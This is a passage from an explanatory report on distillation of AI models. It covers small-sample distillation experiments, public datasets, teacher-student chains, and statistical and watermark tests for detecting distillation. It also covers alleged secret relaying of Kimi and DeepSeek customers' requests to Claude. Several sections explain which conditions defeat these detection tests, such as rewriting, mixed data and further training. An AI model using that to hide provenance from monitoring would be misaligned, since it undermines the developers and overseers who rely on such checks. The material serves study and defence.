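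For the experiment that Reuters cites, the researchers selected about 5,000 samples in which the model reflected on its own work. They had GPT-4o mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, translate them into Chinese, producing a bilingual set of 10,750 examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters, on this set and compared the result with the unmodified model.

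The student improved on two tests of general answer quality, from 81.6 to 88.0 and from 77.2 to 87.2, although its new training data contained only mathematics. It also became less likely to agree with users' false claims. But its score fell from 69.1 to 62.7 on a set of Chinese factual questions, and from 92.0 to 86.5 on one of three safety tests. The examples seem to have taught the model to answer more carefully without giving it more facts.

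In a separate mathematics experiment, Huang and colleagues trained another Qwen model on the distilled samples. It solved 13 of 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, while o1-preview, an early version of o1, solved 12. The margin is very thin, and the comparison includes no score for the Qwen model before distillation, so it does not show how much the teacher's answers contributed. The student also may not have beaten its teacher, because the teacher may have been o1-mini, which solved 21 of the 30 problems. *O1 Replication Journey* mostly refers to the teacher as o1, but its results table labels the student a distilled o1-mini model, and *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of attempts to reproduce o1, takes o1-mini to be the teacher.

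The numbers are tiny compared with the campaigns Anthropic describes. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges are about 2,400 times as many as 5,375. At the average rate Anthropic reported for Alibaba between May and July, 5,375 exchanges would take less than five minutes. A single account limited to 500 exchanges a day could collect them in 11 days. Ten such accounts could collect a pool of 30,000, from which a trainer might choose the best 5,000, in six days.

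Monitoring query volume is therefore unlikely to reveal a project of this size, even when the trainer queries the teacher directly, as the Shanghai researchers did. OpenAI might have recognised their requests by content, since the researchers asked for reasoning that the company meant to hide. A buyer of the finished set would send no requests. At a few thousand tokens per example, the set would take up about 100 megabytes, which fits easily on a memory stick.

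This doesn't mean that 5,000 answers can replace 13 million. The Qwen model already knew a lot of mathematics, and a small set can bring out or redirect existing skills more easily than it can create new ones. MiniMax allegedly wanted agentic coding, which covers many tools and situations. Volume still helps the developer find trainers who need breadth, but the developer can't conclude from a low count that little of value has left its systems.

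### Public datasets and the open web

People have also published model outputs for anyone to use. In March 2023 a group at Stanford University released Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers, together with a small Llama model fine-tuned on them. The group had generated the set with one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models for less than $500. In its log, OpenAI would have seen a single customer sending many similar requests. Anyone who later downloaded the file could train on OpenAI's outputs without an OpenAI account.

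ShareGPT, a browser extension and website from the same period, let ChatGPT users publish their conversations. Another academic group trained the Vicuna chatbot on about 70,000 of them. No analysis of the log could have identified this as a distillation campaign, because the users only wanted answers, and the idea of training on their conversations came later.

In 2024 the research institute Ai2 and academic partners released a larger collection, WildChat, with a million ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in return for agreeing to publication. Some newer datasets use open-weight teachers instead. OpenThoughts, for example, published 1.2 million examples in 2025 with reasoning generated by Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Dataset builders can see an open-weight teacher's full reasoning, and its licence may allow training on the outputs.

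The teacher model's developer can download a public dataset and may recognise its own model's answers, but it cannot tell who has trained on them. Even if the publisher withdraws the dataset, existing copies remain usable.

Developers can also train on another model's answers by accident, because web text now includes answers that people have copied from chatbots into forums, articles and code repositories. DeepSeek said in the supplementary material to its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 that it had not deliberately added synthetic data when training its base model. But some of the web pages it collected, it said, contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and the base model may have learned from these indirectly. Outsiders cannot check this account without the training data, but the mechanism is plausible and would affect any developer that trains on recent web pages.

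Users' conversations can also reach the web. In July, *Anthropic criticized for privacy-by-design failures due to alleged exposure of user data* (Cox, 2026) reported that Google's search results included many users' Claude chats and creations. Companies collecting training data can often find the same pages that search engines do, although this does not show that anyone trained on these chats.

The amounts could be large. If a developer trains on 45 trillion tokens and one token in 10,000 comes from other models' published answers, that is 4.5 billion tokens, or 4.5 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. This is more than the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February. The student can learn from these answers even if nobody intended it to, but the effect would probably be weaker than that of a deliberate campaign, because nobody chose the answers for their value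 and they are scattered among 10,000 times as much other text.

### Students that teach other students

A model trained on another model's outputs can in turn generate training data for others. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, on July 15, 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company built Inkling from scratch but used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training.

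Thinking Machines Lab's announcement, *Inkling*, reports that the model first learned from 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The company then fine-tuned it on synthetic data from Kimi K2.5 and other open-weight models to give it a starting point for reinforcement learning. This fine-tuning used a small fraction of the computing power, and most of the rest went into more than 30 million practice attempts at tasks. The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’* adds that the company intends its next model to use entirely self-contained data for this later part of training.

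Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions data that the company "synthetically generated or augmented", and its *Training Data Documentation* lists synthetic data among its internally generated sources, but neither formal disclosure names Kimi or any other teacher. The company volunteered that information in its announcement, which suggests that it saw nothing improper in the practice. A less forthcoming developer could have published the same two documents and never disclosed the teacher.

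Moonshot may have had no way to observe Thinking Machines' use of Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, and Thinking Machines does not say where it ran the model. If it used its own or rented machines, Moonshot had no log of the requests. By contrast, when someone resells a Claude transcript, Anthropic at least has a record of the original exchange.

The chain has since grown longer. Thinking Machines trained an early version of Inkling-Small partly by distillation from Inkling, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) dates the finished model's release to July 30. Information theory limits what such a chain can pass on. Write T for a first teacher, S₁ for its student and S₂ for a model that learns about T only through S₁'s answers. The data-processing inequality then gives

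I(T; S₂) ≤ I(T; S₁)

where I measures how much one model reveals about another. S₂ cannot recover anything about T that S₁ failed to learn, and it will miss whatever S₁ knows but does not express in the sampled answers. The limit no longer holds if S₂ also picks up T's outputs elsewhere, for instance from the web.

The inequality applies to what a model inherits, not to its overall ability, because each model also learns from other data. After further reinforcement learning on coding, Inkling-Small scored 80.2% on a standard test of software repairs, compared with Inkling's 77.6%. Refusals can also change along the chain. In Thinking Machines Lab's own comparison on a benchmark of harmful requests, where higher scores indicate stronger safeguards, Inkling scored 78.0% and Kimi K2.5 scored 54.1%.

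Despite Anthropic's accusations against Moonshot, the published evidence does not show that Inkling has indirectly learned from Claude. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the release of Kimi K2.5 on January 27, so the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic dates to May through July came too late to shape that model. The 3.4 million exchanges in Anthropic's February count could have taken place before the release, but Anthropic has not said when they occurred or which Kimi model, if any, Moonshot trained on them.

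## Testing a released model for signs that it was distilled

Once a student is public, a tester can also look for evidence of distillation in the student itself. The tester can study its answers and, if it is open-weight, compute the probability it assigns to any piece of text. Researchers have proposed several statistical tests for whether a model learned from a particular teacher. They differ in the access they need and in how easily ordinary changes to the student defeat them.

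### Models that give another model's name

A model giving the wrong name for itself is the sign that users tend to notice first. In December 2024, for example, DeepSeek's V3 model often told users that it was ChatGPT. Such answers are weak evidence of distillation, because the model may have learned the name from chatbot answers that its developer collected by accident with other web text.

The name can also come from the system prompt, an instruction that whoever runs the model places before the user's question. The sample prompts in Zhang, Choi and colleagues' *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) begin by identifying the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. Anyone running the model could put another name there, and a screenshot of the answer would not show the system prompt.

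A model that gives its own name may still have been distilled from Claude, because a trainer can replace "Claude" throughout the data before training. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of models distilled from Claude sometimes call themselves Claude, and that 10% of other models do too. If a model called itself Claude, the odds that it was distilled from Claude would triple, so a probability of 1 in 50 would rise to only about 1 in 17.

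Habits of style have similar problems. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on 200 mathematical problems, every answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 had numbered "Step" headings, and a third of the answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet included the phrase "Let's solve this step by step". A student model may copy these habits, but people use the same phrases, and a trainer can suppress them by giving the teacher model detailed formatting instructions. The more serious tests therefore use the probabilities of whole answers.

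### Distillation inference

Because of how distillation works, a student should assign unusually high probabilities to text that its teacher wrote. The difficulty is in deciding how high is unusual. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, treat the problem as a choice between two hypotheses:

- H₀: the suspect's developer trained it independently, without the teacher's outputs.
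- H₁: the suspect's developer trained it on the teacher's outputs.

To find out what results to expect under each hypothesis, the researchers trained 100 "shadow" models, 50 distilled from the teacher and 50 independent. The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the suspects and shadows were all fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B. Each shadow learned from a random half of the same 500 questions. The distilled shadows learned to reproduce the teacher's reasoning, and the independent shadows learned only from the reference answers.

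For each question, the tester feeds the teacher's reasoning to a model and records g, the average log-probability that the model assigns to the teacher's tokens. The distilled shadows give 50 values of g, which the tester summarises as a bell curve, and the independent shadows give a second curve. The suspect's own value then receives the score

λ = log (height of the distilled curve at g ÷ height of the independent curve at g)

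Suppose that on one question the distilled shadows average −0.8 and the independent ones −0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the suspect's value is −0.75, λ is (0.15² − 0.05²) / (2 × 0.2²), or 0.25, which means the value is only about 1.3 times as likely under H₁ as under H₀. Single questions were similarly weak evidence in the experiment, where a distilled model outscored an independent one only about two times in three. But when Chen and Du added up λ over all 500 questions, every distilled shadow had a higher total than every independent one.

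The last step converts the suspect's total into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if H₀ is true:

p = (1 + k) / (M + 1)

Here M is the number of independent shadows and k is the number of them that score at least as high as the suspect. With 50 shadows, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, just under 0.02, however closely the suspect resembles the teacher. A p-value of 0.001 would require 999 independent shadows.

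At a significance level of 0.02, the test flagged every distilled suspect (a true positive rate of 1.0) and none of the independent ones. Chen and Du do not say how many separate suspects they trained, so the 50 shadows of each kind are the best guide to how precise the result is. A test that catches 94% of distilled models would still catch 50 out of 50 about one time in 20.

Chen and Du estimated the 2% false positive rate by testing each independent shadow against the others. One shadow in any group has to score highest, so the estimate was 2% with 50 shadows, 10% with 10, and 20% with five. None of these figures comes from observing how often the test accuses innocent models in the real world.

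A more serious problem is that the independent shadow models learned from reference answers, while the distilled models learned from written-out reasoning, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. An innocent developer might have trained a model on its own reasoning data, or on reasoning from a different teacher whose terms permit this. Such a model could score higher than all 50 independent models merely because it has learned to write reasoning. The experiment did not include any such models.

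The test also requires a lot of access. The tester needs the suspect's token probabilities, although a cruder version worked equally well here. It checks only whether the suspect's most likely next token matches the teacher's. The tester must also know which questions the suspect's developer sent, which in practice means having the teacher's request log and linking the right accounts to that developer. Someone also has to train the shadows from the suspect's base model with a similar method, which is affordable for a model with 3 billion parameters but would be very expensive for a leading commercial one.

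### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Rawat and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, and one at OpenAI, avoid both the logs and the shadows. They compare the suspect with an earlier model from the same family and measure which candidate teacher's text has become easier for it to predict. For each answer, the score is

f = ℓ_R − ℓ_S

where ℓ is the average loss per token, so that lower values mean better prediction. R is the earlier reference model and S is the suspect.

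Subtracting the suspect's loss from the earlier version's corrects for text that is easy for every model. Suppose the suspect's loss is 0.9 on teacher A's answers and 1.2 on teacher B's, and the earlier version's losses were 1.0 and 1.6. The suspect has improved by 0.1 on A's answers and 0.4 on B's, which suggests that B was the teacher, even though the suspect's loss is lower on A's answers.

In the controlled experiments, Rawat and colleagues distilled four small models from three teachers, using two sets of questions. Of the 24 resulting students, they kept the 19 that had improved at mathematics. The method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19, even though the tester used different questions from the trainer. Using the suspect's loss alone failed for every student of two of the three teachers. In one trial, 32 training examples were enough to distinguish the right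 teacher. The method also picked the right teacher from ten candidates for seven public models whose developers say they trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

Those results depend on the true teacher being on the list. In practice, the tester usually has to decide whether any candidate was a teacher. To decide this, Rawat and colleagues require the top candidate to lead the runner-up by more than a threshold on both sets of questions. They chose the threshold using some of the models and tested it on the rest. When they chose it using other students of the same teachers, the test detected 13 of the 19 students. When they removed the true teacher from the list, the test produced no false positives.

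The test did much worse on teachers that were not used to set the threshold. When the true teacher was removed, it wrongly named another model as the teacher for 5 of the 19 students. It detected only one of seven students of Llama 3.3, the only teacher that does not write long reasoning. It detected six of the seven public students of DeepSeek-R1 with no false positives, but here too the threshold was set using the other students of R1.

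The test needs token probabilities from both the suspect model and a suitable earlier version of it, and for good results it also needs the teacher's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues gave the method only R1's final answers, it did not identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven public models. Developers who hide reasoning to make distillation less useful therefore also make this test less useful to outsiders. The developer still has the hidden reasoning and could run the test with it, but a student that wasn't trained on that reasoning might not match it.

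Rawat and colleagues also tried the method on models of disputed origin. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the leading candidate was DeepSeek-R1, which came out between QwQ's preview and its final version. For DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. For GPT-OSS, OpenAI's own open-weight model, the leading candidates were DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview.

This last result shows why such rankings are hard to interpret. OpenAI could have trained GPT-OSS on o1, and the Chinese models may also have learned from o1, directly or indirectly. In that case, GPT-OSS would resemble them because they all learned from o1, without having learned from either of them. The main comparison for the larger GPT-OSS model also used a poor reference model, GPT-2 XL, which was the nearest open relative available but is several generations older. Rawat and colleagues call these comparisons preliminary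 and draw no firm conclusions from them.

### Finding the questions used in training

Token Probability Deviation, the method in Zhang and colleagues' 2025 paper, addresses the narrower problem of estimating whether a particular question was in a student model's distillation data. It is mainly meant to detect students that were trained on the problems in a public test, which makes their scores misleading.

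The method relies on a student being more certain of its words when it answers a familiar question. The tester asks the question, has the student choose its most likely token at each step, and records the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on for the first 300 tokens. With the settings in the main experiments, the score is the average of

(1 − pᵢ)^0.6

over the tokens whose probability is below 1. A token with a probability of 0.99 adds about 0.06 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.66. Low scores suggest that the student trained on the question.

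Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models of three sizes on three public sets of 817 to 1,000 reasoning examples, holding back a fifth of each set for comparison. The test worked best on the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, when it was trained on reasoning from Google's Gemini. In that case, a randomly chosen training question scored lower than a held-back one 92% of the time. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the held-back questions, the test flagged 47% of the training questions. For the same model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 65% and 11%.

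Results also depended on how the trainer used the data. On the first measure, where guessing would give 50%, the result for the smallest model was 86% after five passes through the data but 58% after three. It was 67% when the same model trained on 10,000 examples from a larger collection. If a company trained a model on millions of answers and used each only once or twice, the signs of distillation would probably be weaker.

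The test needs the student's token probabilities and a list of possible questions, but not the teacher or its outputs. It therefore cannot identify a teacher, since a student could know a question from a textbook or from another model's answer to it. The result would be more informative if a developer tested unusual questions from its log that a suspicious cluster of accounts had sent. The developer could then compare them with similar questions that nobody had sent. Zhang and colleagues did not try this.

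### Watermarks that pass to the student

The teacher's developer can make later testing easier by marking the teacher's answers before sending them out. A language model often has several reasonable choices for the next word, such as "overcast" or "grey", and normally picks between them using a random number. A text watermark replaces that random number with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding few words. The text still reads normally, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match the calculated numbers.

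In one common design, the key and the preceding tokens determine how the vocabulary is split into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the watermarked model chooses green tokens more often. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes how to look for this pattern in another model. The tester feeds the suspect model a text and counts how many of its next-token choices, one at each position, are green. A model that had never seen the watermark would make about 5,000 green choices out of 10,000 independent ones, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,200 or more, at least four standard deviations above that, would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tries.

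*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that a watermark's pattern can pass into a student model, which the paper calls "radioactive" because it carries a trace of its training data. If the tester knew which texts the trainer might have used, the student's answers alone gave a p-value below 0.00001 even when only 1% of the training data was watermarked. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), which gives fuller results from this work, reports that about 10% of the training data must be watermarked for detection when the tester has only answers and does not know the texts.

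More recently, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, watermarked a DeepSeek model's reasoning on mathematical problems in three ways, and trained a small Qwen model on roughly 2,000 examples of each kind. All three watermarks passed to the students. The test for the researchers' own watermark gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁰. That test needs the student's weights and training texts, so it suits a developer who has kept the teacher's log and is examining an open-weight student.

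*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, developed at Meta, that needs only answers from the suspected student. The teacher writes one set of answers under its real watermark key and one under each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used in public. The tester then calculates how the parameters of a small, unrelated model would have to change to make each set more likely, and does the same for the suspect's answers. After removing the changes that text from ordinary models would also cause, the tester checks which key's changes are most similar to the suspect's. The p-value comes from the same kind of ranking as in distillation inference, with decoy keys in place of independent shadows. Generating text under 999 decoy keys takes much less compute than training 999 models, and the same text can be reused for every suspect.

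Chang and colleagues tested this on 1,200 student models, 50 for each of 24 model designs. At a nominal false positive rate of 0.1%, they detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The best earlier method that uses only answers detected 29% and 1% in the same two cases. Most of the missed students had learned little from the teacher, so they were the least valuable copies.

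The nominal false-alarm rate is an average over possible keys, but a developer uses one key for a long time. At a nominal rate of 5%, the typical key falsely flagged about 4% of the ordinary models, but the worst key flagged about a quarter. A developer should therefore test its key on models of known origin before accusing anyone. A negative result also applies only to the subject of the questions. The students had learned mathematics from the teacher, and the test detected almost none of them when Chang and colleagues used questions from programming or general conversation instead.

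Watermarks may soon matter for the disputes over Claude. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 14, 2026) announced that future Claude models would watermark their text using a version of SynthID, a method from Google DeepMind. SynthID was one of the watermarks that passed to students in both recent experiments. Chang and colleagues detected a three-token SynthID watermark in 78% of 50 students at the 0.1% level.

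The distillation campaigns that Anthropic has described in detail took place before it announced the watermark, so student models trained on those answers would not carry it. Several of the alleged campaigns targeted coding skills, and Anthropic notes that code usually contains less of the watermark than prose because it offers fewer interchangeable choices. Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with European Union law and did not mention distillation in the announcement. The watermark does not identify the user, so even a clear trace of it in a student model would not show which account supplied the text.

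Two other designs do not depend on the wording of answers. *Asking Back* (2026) describes a mark in the teacher's conversational behaviour, which its students then imitate. Across 63 students, the behaviour appeared at 89% of the expected rate in Gemma models but only 45% in Qwen models. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes a mark that passes to the student through numerical scores alone. This could help detect distillation by trainers who use the teacher only to grade answers, as Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and Zhipu sometimes did.

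### Mixed data, rewriting and further training

Trainers usually combine a teacher's answers with other sources, edit the text or continue training afterwards, often for reasons unrelated to avoiding detection. The table shows how the tests performed under these conditions. In the watermark rows, the figures for further training are the shares of students detected at a 1% false positive rate, with a watermark that depends on the three preceding tokens.

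| Test | What the tester needs | Mixed data | Rewriting | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation inference | Token probabilities, the teacher, its logs | Not tested | Lower scores, but still flagged at the 5% level | Not tested |
| Reference-based detection | Token probabilities, an earlier version, candidate teachers' outputs | Not tested systematically | Not tested | Not tested |
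| Token Probability Deviation | Token probabilities, possible questions | Not tested | First measure falls from 92% to 69% when the questions are reworded | Not tested |
| Watermark, from answers | Answers, the secret key, the teacher | No better than chance if 10% or less has the mark; over 90% detected if 75% has it | Signal weakens | 1% to 4% detected |
| Watermark, from weights | Weights, the secret key, training texts | Strong evidence with 10% marked | Signal remains | 95% to 100% detected |

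The many untested combinations are a serious gap, because commercial models typically go through several rounds of training on data from many sources. Rawat and colleagues, for example, designed their experiments around a single teacher used in the last stage of training. When a trainer had given the teacher highly customised instructions, their method's accuracy at identifying the teacher fell from 100% to 50%. Accuracy rose to 75% when the researchers first showed the candidate teachers some of the student's answers.

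Access to the weights can make a large difference when testing for a watermark. Chang and colleagues continued training their students on unmarked examples of general reasoning and of mathematics in several languages. Afterwards, the test that used the students' answers detected almost none of them, while the test that used the weights and training texts still detected nearly all. Reinforcement learning and mild compression of the model had little effect on either test.

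A company that offers its student only through its own service therefore gives outsiders much less to test than one that publishes the weights, but it makes people's use of the student easier to monitor.

### From a flagged model to a probable one

Even an excellent test can wrongly flag many models if someone applies it to every model on a public website. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 released models, 20 of which were distilled from its own. The test detects all 20, but it has a false positive rate of 2%, so it also flags about 20 of the other 980. Only about half of the roughly 40 flagged models were distilled from the developer's model.

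A model that is not a student has a 2% chance of being flagged by the test. This differs from the probability that a flagged model is not a student, which is about 50% here and depends on how common students are among the models tested. If there were 200 students instead of 20, the test would flag 200 models correctly and 16 wrongly.

Lowering the false positive rate helps more than perfecting detection. For the easier watermark, Chang and colleagues report a detection rate of 79% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. At those rates, the developer would find about 16 of the 20 students and wrongly flag about one other model. A test that wrongly flagged 5 in every 19 models, as reference-based detection did with unfamiliar teachers, would produce about 258 false positives.

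A second test on the flagged models would remove some errors, but several tests may make the same mistake if an innocent model resembles the teacher because both learned from a third model. Evidence of a different kind is more useful. If the developer already believes, based on request logs, that there is a 50% chance a company distilled its model, a positive result from the test with the 2% false positive rate would raise that probability to about 98%. These tests are therefore better for checking a specific suspicion than for searching for suspects.

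A positive result, if correct, shows that the student's training data included some text from the teacher or from a model that learned from it. The test cannot distinguish between a developer who queried the teacher under false names, one who bought transcripts and one who downloaded a public dataset. Attribution still depends on logs and other records, and how a court would treat the result is a separate question.

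A test may show the teacher's developer that an open-weight model was distilled from its own, but it will not show who else has downloaded the model or what they are asking it to do.

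## How the uses of Kimi and DeepSeek became known

Anthropic alleges that the companies behind Kimi and DeepSeek secretly passed customers' requests to Claude, which let Anthropic see what some people were asking those models. When a distilled model answers requests itself, the original developer cannot see them. Researchers and journalists then have to rely on leaked files, purchasing records, technical mistakes and statistics from the companies that host models.

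### Customer requests that reached Claude

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded requests from Kimi customers to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 of these requests in one ten-day period, most of them to Opus, a line of large Claude models. The requests came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan.

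DeepSeek was allegedly more selective about which requests it relayed. Its software checked incoming requests for text that identifies coding programs such as Claude Code and OpenCode, which can run on several companies' models. It tagged the customers who used these programs and relayed some of their requests to Opus. Anthropic gives no separate count for DeepSeek's relay.

As a result, Anthropic received material that people had meant to send to a Chinese company. One Kimi user submitted archived surveillance-camera data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The data covered hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside facilities of China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Anthropic judged that the user was probably affiliated with the PLA. An engineer building an internal system for a large state-owned company disclosed code and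 working login credentials from several major Chinese companies.

DeepSeek's relay exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. They came from an IT operator handling data from an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence. Anthropic also saw requests from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police, including a tool that uses national ID numbers to compare people's movements with police records.

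The account and network data belonged to the proxy services, so Anthropic must have identified these people mainly from what they wrote and uploaded. Such evidence works well for an engineer who pastes in a company's internal code, but it is less conclusive for the surveillance user, since a police officer or a security contractor might also have data from cameras outside a military site. Anthropic does not publish its reasons for suspecting a link to the PLA.

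Anthropic also does not explain how it knew that customers received Claude's answers. It may have learned this from the conversations themselves. A program that uses a model through an API normally resends the whole conversation with each new message, so the log would include the customer's replies to Claude's answers. In Xiaomi's case, Anthropic found no sign that customers received Claude's answers. It says Xiaomi saved customers' sessions with its own MiMo models and replayed them to Claude to make training data.

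The relayed requests are a poor guide to what Kimi's customers typically do. They averaged about 30,000 a day, but Anthropic does not say what share of Kimi's traffic this was, and it is unclear how Moonshot chose them. DeepSeek's method would over-represent programmers, and Anthropic picked its published examples because they were notable. Anthropic published its findings in September and dates Moonshot's wider campaign to May through July, so the public probably learned of the requests weeks or months after Anthropic received them.

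### The same request without the relay

Anthropic could read the surveillance request because Claude was answering it. The user's data went to Moonshot, then through a proxy account to the computers running Claude, which needed the full text to answer.

If Moonshot had used Kimi instead, Kimi would have analysed the data on Moonshot's servers and Anthropic would have seen nothing, even if Kimi had learned everything it knew about analysing such data from Claude. Moonshot could still have logged the request. If the user had run an open-weight Kimi model on a military network, Moonshot would have had no record either.

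When Anthropic bans the accounts behind a relay, it can also no longer see the relay's customers. Moonshot can send their next requests to Kimi instead, and the customers may notice only a change in the quality of the answers.

The relayed requests show what customers wanted from Kimi but not what Kimi could do, because Claude handled them. Anthropic does not say how Claude responded to the surveillance data.

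Occasionally, someone who uses a privately run model describes that use to a monitored model. OpenAI reported that a ChatGPT user, apparently linked to Chinese law enforcement, tried to draft a status report on covert influence operations. The operations used locally installed models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, to write content and to monitor and profile targets. OpenAI learned of this only because the user also consulted ChatGPT. It could not see the prompts that the operators gave to the local models.

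### Privacy and the companies' replies

Kimi's customers had agreed to deal with Moonshot, but if Anthropic is right, their data also went to a proxy service that could copy it and to Anthropic, an American company whose terms they had never accepted. Anthropic says it does not know whether Moonshot told them. It thinks the practices of Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi were probably inconsistent with privacy laws and with the companies' own terms. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, said it would be "a large privacy scandal" if Anthropic or a competitor did the same, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*.

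Some of the affected people were outside China. Anthropic says that many of the exchanges came through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, and that they contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages. It says it has no indication that the data in Xiaomi's case included any from Americans.

Anthropic competes with these companies and benefits if customers distrust them. But if the relay took place, it put customers at risk, because anyone who handles a working password can misuse it or lose it. Anthropic's staff also examined confidential material from people who did not know Anthropic had it, and published descriptions of some of it. Anthropic does not say whether it warned the organisations whose credentials it received.

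A customer who wants to avoid secret relays can download an open-weight model and run it privately. This protects the customer's data for the same reason it prevents outside monitoring.

NDTV Profit reports that Moonshot declined to comment on the allegations and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request sent outside business hours. On September 12, Moonshot denied online rumours about its founder and staff and said it had reported the rumours to the police, according to Global Times' *月之暗面Kimi：已报案* (2026). The statement did not mention Claude. China's Commerce Ministry had already rejected the broader accusations of industrial-scale distillation and threatened countermeasures, but neither its statement nor Moonshot's addressed the relay.

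### Unit 61716 and the GoLaxy files

Remler and Hayum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the American think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that the consequences of unauthorised distillation are already visible in how the Chinese state uses AI. One of its examples is PLA Unit 61716, which it describes as responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan. It states that the unit "has been documented working with a Chinese firm on a DeepSeek-powered AI system", but the underlying evidence is weaker than this wording suggests.

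The paper cites The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), an article about GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. An employee unhappy about pay and working conditions appears to have leaked the company's internal files. Researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained them and later opened an archive. *The GoLaxy Documents*, by Goldstein and Benson, presents the archive as evidence of large-scale influence operations. The Times article describes software for tracking public opinion and producing propaganda, and it reports that GoLaxy worked for China's main spy agency, but it does not name Unit 61716. Its information about DeepSeek comes from GoLaxy's website, where the company announced that its public-facing platform had begun using the model.

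Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research organisation, linked GoLaxy to the unit in a separate analysis of the files. According to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), page 379 of the files lists the unit among GoLaxy's active clients. Together, the two accounts suggest that GoLaxy had the unit as a client and used DeepSeek in a public product, but they do not show that GoLaxy gave the unit a system that ran on DeepSeek.

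The dates make the connection more doubtful. Goldstein and Benson identify the model on GoLaxy's platform as DeepSeek-R1 in an essay reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025). DeepSeek released that model in January 2025, but most of the files are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

GoLaxy denies that it built a bot network, did any work related to Hong Kong or elections, or has ties to any government body. GoLaxy began removing references to its national security work from its website after The New York Times contacted the company. Anyone trying to confirm the claim about DeepSeek would have to rely on that website or saved copies of it.

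*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a study of China's influence industry, says the files give an unusually detailed view of a Chinese company in this business. But they cover only one company, and some were about five years old when they became public in August 2025. The New York Times could not tell from the files whether GoLaxy had used its system to write and distribute propaganda automatically.

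### Military procurement records

The PLA publishes some evidence when it invites companies to bid for contracts. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds these requests strikingly explicit about the sensitive capabilities the PLA wants. In June 2025 a US official said that procurement records of the PLA and related defence bodies mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times, according to Taipei Times (2025). Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, concluded from such documents that the PLA was adopting DeepSeek. The Decoder reports that a later Reuters review found several army procurement documents that named DeepSeek and only one that named Qwen.

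These records appeared fairly quickly, since the official spoke only five months after DeepSeek released R1. It is harder to tell from them how much the PLA uses the model. A single project may produce an invitation to bid, an amendment and an award notice, so 150 mentions could refer to far fewer than 150 projects. Invitations also don't show whether a supplier delivered what the buyer wanted. According to The Jerusalem Post, Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the documents it reviewed had been built. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, describes a Chinese defence contractor's claim to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for analysing public information, but contractors benefit from advertising such sales.

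The records also miss some use. DeepSeek's weights are free, so a unit that already has suitable computers can install the model without buying anything. The PLA is also unlikely to publish its most secret contracts. Nobody can tell from the public records whether they cover most of the PLA's use of DeepSeek or a small part of it.

### How Cursor's use of Kimi came to light

Businesses can also build products on a student without naming it. In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of coding software, released a model called Composer 2 without saying which model it was built on. Within days, a user examining the software's network traffic found an internal identifier that included the name of Kimi K2.5. Cursor then confirmed that it had made Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5 further, and a co-founder acknowledged that the company should have said so at launch.

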